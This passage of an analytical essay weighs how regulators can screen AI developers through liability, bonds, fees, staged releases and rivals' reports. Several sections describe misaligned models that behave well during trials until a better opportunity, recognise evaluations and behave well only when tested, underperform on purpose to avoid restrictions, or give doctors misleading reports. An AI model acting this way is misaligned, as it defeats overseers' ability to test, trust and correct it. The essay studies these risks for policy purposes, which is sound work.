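However, immunity is a seriously flawed way to screen developers if it covers the harm that the regulator is worried about. Suppose victims of an incident could collect $100 billion. Full immunity would save the doubtful developer an expected $10 billion and the confident one only $0.1 billion. Even if the certifier passed just 5% of bad models and 95% of good ones, applying would be worth $500 million to the doubtful developer and $95 million to the confident one. Any fee between those amounts would drive away the confident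 developer and keep the doubtful one.

Ball's version avoids some of this by covering only misuse. Two equally capable models may be about equally useful to criminals whether or not they are aligned, so the immunity may be worth roughly the same to both developers. But it may be hard to decide which incidents count as misuse, as it was at first with the Hugging Face attack. A developer facing a huge claim would have a strong incentive to argue that a customer's instructions caused the harm.

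California considered a similar bargain. Early versions of SB 813 recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that presumption. Under the signed law, a court may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not as conclusive, so a certified developer still has to worry about what its own logs contain. A state that wanted to offer a stronger reward could choose one that is worth about as much to a developer with a doubtful model as to any other, such as eligibility for government contracts. A fee could then discourage the developer with the doubtful model in the usual way.

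## What if the developer is sincere and wrong?

Liability, bonds and application fees can show a regulator that a developer believes its model is aligned, but not that the belief is true. This difference hasn't mattered so far because both hypothetical developers judged their own models correctly.

Suppose a third developer sincerely believes its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident, but the real chance is 10%. Strict liability keeps the doubtful developer off the market, but this overconfident one releases its model because it expects to pay only $0.5 billion, the same as the confident developer. It would also post a $200 billion bond, because it expects to forfeit $0.2 billion when the correct figure is $20 billion. It would pay any application fee that the confident developer would pay.

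The damage depends on how common such mistakes are. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and the developers of one dangerous model in ten sincerely think it safe. Under strict liability, 91% of released models are good, and society gains an average of $8.25 billion per developer, compared with $9.75 billion if nobody made mistakes. The gain disappears only if developers misjudge 65% of dangerous models. A release is therefore good evidence if confident developers are usually right, but the regulator can't tell whether they are just because they are willing to accept liability.

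Banks have the same problem with borrowers. Manove and Padilla (1999), in *Banking (Conservatively) with Optimists*, modelled lenders trying to tell realistic entrepreneurs from optimists who may be clever, knowledgeable and "completely sincere". They found that competition can make banks lend too freely to optimists, and that demanding a lot of collateral makes the market even less efficient. Collateral works much like a bond, and someone who is sure of repaying a loan doesn't mind pledging a house.

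Lenders may be able to identify some optimists by the loans they choose. Landier and Thesmar concluded in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* that when only debt is available, short-term loans suit optimists best, while realists prefer long-term loans. A regulator could similarly offer a cheap licence that lapses if bad evidence appears, which an optimist would expect to keep. But this only separates developers whose beliefs differ, and the confident and overconfident developers would choose the same licence because both believe the figure is 0.1%.

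A test of the model itself doesn't have this weakness. If the test passes 5% of bad models, an overconfident developer with a bad model will pay the fee because it expects to pass, then fail 95% of the time. Overconfident developers also make the screening rule easier to defend. If the fee keeps out every bad model, the regulator has to refuse failed models that it has good reason to think are safe. But if more than about 3.3% of applicants are overconfident, a failed model is risky enough to justify refusing it.

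### Charging for harm when beliefs differ

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which revises a 2025 version, examines how to regulate developers that are more optimistic than the rest of society. In its model, a developer can sell an AI product in two periods, the short run and the long run. Each user adds to a harm of unknown size that falls on everybody. The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees. In the 2025 version, the developer suffers the harm as any household does, while the 2026 version also allows for a developer that escapes it.

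One remedy is strict liability in the form of a tax, which charges the developer for any harm after it occurs. This works if the developer and society agree about the risk, because the developer then weighs the harm as society would. If the developer's estimate of the harm is lower than society's, it overvalues release by the difference. If a regulator puts the risk at 10% and a developer puts it at 0.1%, their estimates of the expected charge differ by $49.5 billion. To deter that developer, the charge for an incident would have to exceed $20 trillion, which would also deter the well-informed confident developer.

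The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance on the harm to others that the regulator expects. The developer's own estimate of that harm would then no longer affect its decision, but the developer may still misjudge its own losses. Suppose an incident would cost others $500 billion and the developer $50 billion, and the regulator puts the chance of an incident at 3.8%. Release is worth $20 billion and has an expected cost of $20.9 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. The tax is $19 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to lose only $50 million of its own, so it releases the model, expecting to gain $0.95 billion after the tax.

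Adding $1.85 billion to the tax would correct for this optimism, but the regulator can't calculate that figure without knowing what the developer believes. If it asks, the developer will claim to believe 3.8% and avoid the surcharge. The tax therefore rewards developers for sounding more worried than they are, although they usually gain by sounding more confident.

### A limited release before a full one

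Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a rule that makes the developer's beliefs irrelevant. If the regulator expects little harm, it allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period, revises its estimate based on what happens, and then either approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so whatever its exact beliefs, it releases the product to as many users as the limit allows.

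A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information, but it exposes more people to harm. Suppose there are 100 million potential users, and a trial on *m* million of them has a √*m* chance of revealing the risk, so a trial on one million would certainly reveal it. Suppose also that the expected future gain from knowing the risk, per potential user, is 1% of the net harm that each trial user causes now. The trial is then worth √*m* − *m*, measured in units of the harm done by a million trial users. This value is greatest when *m* is 0.25, so the regulator should allow 250,000 users, which gives it a 50% chance of learning the risk. An optimist who put the gain at 2% would want the full million.

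In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, and a tax on each user generally does not. This comparison slightly understates what taxes can do, because in the second period a regulator can tax away all the revenue from a harmful product, which works as well as a ban. The problem is in the first period, when developers with different beliefs respond to the same tax by running trials of different sizes. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer whose trial was the wrong size would also solve this, but it would in effect be a rule about trial sizes.

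Regulators have some experience with limited releases. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes" since Britain introduced one in 2015. In a sandbox, firms try new products on a restricted group of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example from AI. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a developer would limit a release to learn about its risks.

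### What the trial assumes

A trial is useful only if the regulator can still stop the product afterwards. The regulator couldn't do that if thieves had copied the model or the developer had published it for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator has to allow or forbid the product based on its initial estimate. In the two-developer example, the regulator would again refuse both.

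The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. If that were true of the doubtful developer's AI system, a trial on 1% of users would reduce the expected harm from $50 billion to $0.5 billion. But the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers.

Another assumption is that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a trial is as likely to exaggerate the danger as to understate it. But a misaligned model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity would cause less harm in the trial than later. The trial would then understate the danger, and a larger trial would make the regulator more confident in that underestimate.

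Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so their policy is best only if the regulator has judged the odds correctly. They defend using the regulator's beliefs by assuming that the disagreement is sincere and neither side has seen more evidence. If the developer's optimism came from logs that the regulator hadn't read, overruling the developer would ignore the information in them. They accept that charging developers for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited, and courts can make developers pay.

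However, a regulator can be right to insist on its own estimate even if the developer is the better judge. Suppose the developer's estimate is 0.1%, the regulator's is 10%, and one of them must be right. Approval then requires a 60.6% chance that the developer is right, so the regulator should refuse whenever its own chance of being right is more than about 39%.

Finally, no developer in this model is more worried than the regulator, so the model leaves out developers that are hiding bad news. A trial might still expose problems with such a developer's AI system, but the developer would have good reason to steer trial users away from tasks it knew caused trouble.

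### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Even if every developer is careful, the public is exposed to any one developer's mistake. Strict liability doesn't prevent this, because it deters only the developers that have noticed the danger.

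Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on personal judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good. They suggest that each person should give some weight to what the others think. If all five developers had examined the same dangerous model and a majority had to approve it, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

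That figure is right only if developers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when they use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of any dangerous release in the five-model case would be only 10%, but in that event all five dangerous models would be released. The expected number of dangerous releases is 0.5 either way.

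A rule of waiting for agreement also blocks good ideas that most people misjudge. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for a product whose failure would harm other people 25 times as much as its success would benefit the developer.

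Overconfident developers may also be more successful. A developer that releases five dangerous models in succession has a 59% chance of avoiding a serious incident, and it will have earned $100 billion. A more realistic rival that held back five such models would have earned nothing from them. Investors and executives could easily conclude that the first developer had better judgement.

### What rivals will tell a regulator

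A regulator that distrusts one developer's judgement could ask the others. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) examines how much the regulator would learn if firms could make claims but not prove them. The paper considers innovations that are hard to undo and gives advanced AI as an example. In its model, one firm, the incumbent, already leads the market. The other firms, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves a new technology. If it does, the firm with the best version takes the whole market.

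With no entrants, the incumbent tells the regulator everything the regulator needs to know, because the incumbent profits from the new technology only if its version improves on the existing product, which is also when the regulator wants to approve it. Once there are entrants, the incumbent stays silent about good technology if a rival would dominate the market with it. The entrants recommend approval whenever they would win the market, even with a harmful product, so the regulator can't infer the product's quality from their advice.

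The loss of information can be large. The table covers a hypothetical case in which each firm's version has an even chance of beating the existing product, and the regulator refuses approval unless the incumbent recommends it.

| Number of firms, including the incumbent | Chance that the best version beats the existing product | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
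| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As the number of firms grows, the regulator becomes less likely to approve the technology, even though the technology is more likely to be worth having. With enough firms, a regulator that isn't too afraid of harm switches to approving by default and makes the opposite mistake, letting harmful products through. With fewer firms than that, Callander and Li find that the regulator would do best to give the incumbent a monopoly.

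Applying that conclusion to alignment would be risky. In their model, a firm's profit equals the quality of its product, so a bad product also hurts its maker. Most of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on other people, and a monopolist that bore little of it would recommend a doubtful model as readily as a good one. Their result also assumes that firms with nothing to gain stay silent. With three or more firms, another stable outcome is possible, in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator can spot a single liar, but it requires firms to lobby for their rivals' benefit.

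Callander and Li briefly consider firms that are themselves unsure about the technology. The incumbent may then recommend a product that is good on average but too risky for the regulator. Moderate competition could help, because an incumbent that expects to beat strong rivals probably has a better product. But if the incumbent is overconfident about its own model, its recommendation will be sincere but wrong.

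### When the developer cannot tell either

A developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, but it may still be unable to tell whether the model is aligned. It has to judge the model mostly by its behaviour, as the regulator has to judge the developer. The developer can copy the model, run it thousands of times and examine its inner workings, but these advantages help less if the model can tell when somebody is testing it.

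*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues for dealing with a possibly misaligned AI system. The user would mix tests with real tasks and never reveal which was which. If the system couldn't remember enough to tell them apart, and the user ran enough tests, a misaligned system would either slip up eventually or always behave well to avoid detection, and either outcome would suit the user.

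Real models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from both. Given one transcript of each kind, the best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Developers have since replaced those models with more capable ones. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but Anthropic thought the possibility serious enough to warn investors about it in its draft filing.

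A careful developer can become overconfident if models recognise its tests. Suppose a test catches 90% of bad models that don't recognise it, but bad models recognise it 80% of the time and then behave well. The test catches only 18% of bad models overall. If the developer starts out 50% sure its model is good and assumes the test catches 90% of all bad models, a clean result will make it 91% sure, when it should be only 55% sure. It will estimate the chance of an incident at 1.0% instead of 4.6%. Release is profitable under strict liability if that chance is below 4%, so the developer releases the model and expects to keep $15 billion, while society can expect to lose $2.8 billion.

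*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats the AI model as the better-informed party. The model's type consists of its goals and capabilities. A capable model can pretend to be weak by doing badly on purpose, as researchers have occasionally observed, but a weak model can't pretend to be capable. The developer tests the model and then decides what to let it do.

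Whether the tests help depends on whether more capable models are better or worse aligned. If they are better aligned, the developer can give more freedom to models that do well on the tests. A badly aligned model is too weak to earn that freedom, and a capable one has no reason to hide its ability. In the simplest version of the theory, the developer does as well as if it had known the model's type from the start. If more capable models are worse aligned, the developer would like to restrict them, but they can avoid the restrictions by doing badly on the tests. The developer can then do no better than give every model the same permissions, so testing for ability doesn't help.

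Nobody knows which case fits the next generation of models. Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary, and it relies on models behaving consistently enough to be described as having preferences. Even so, it gives regulators a reason to ask how a developer would know whether its model was underperforming on purpose.

Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting what an AI system can influence when nobody can tell whether it is aligned. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and doctors score 1 for each correct treatment and lose 1 for each wrong one. The AI system is allowed to use a new piece of information that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned system reports this. The doctors then score an average of 0.4 per patient.

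A misaligned system could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This still averages 40%, so it is consistent with everything the doctors know. They would treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and score −0.6. Without the system, they would treat nobody and score zero.

To limit the damage, the doctors can give the system only information that singles out small groups. If 25% of patients needed the treatment and the information picked out only 1% of patients, the system could cause at most that 1% to receive it wrongly. This limit would also reduce the benefit of an aligned system. The method suits software that only gives advice, but a model that can use a computer may affect things nobody meant to put under its influence.

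### Paying developers to find out

Stakes can't directly correct a mistaken belief, but strict liability gives developers a reason to check, as it did for the developer that was 70% sure of its untested model. The table extends that calculation to more confident developers.

| How sure the developer is that its model is good | What a perfect test is worth to it |
|---|---|
| 70% | $9 billion |
| 90% | $3 billion |
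| 99% | $300 million |
| 99.9% | $30 million |

This is a strong argument for liability. A developer that is 99% sure of its model could still justify spending $500,000 a day, OpenAI's rate, to search its records for 600 days. But the incentive is weakest for the developers that most need to check. If the model is bad, the test is worth $30 billion to society, however sure the developer is.

An overconfident developer may also discount what it finds. Landier and Thesmar assume that optimistic entrepreneurs give too little weight to negative information, so they adapt badly when a project goes wrong. A larger penalty might have made OpenAI's staff more cautious after the alarm of June 2026, but only if they had thought an attack was a real possibility. The regulator therefore needs to see the results itself, not just know that the developer paid for them.

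A regulator could also check a developer's judgement on frequent events. Before release, the developer might have to forecast how many times its model will exceed its permissions in the next million tasks, and lose money if the forecast is badly wrong. If it forecasts 10 and outside reviewers count 1,000, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its model, without waiting for a disaster. An accurate forecast would be less informative, because a developer could predict ordinary faults well and still misjudge a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.
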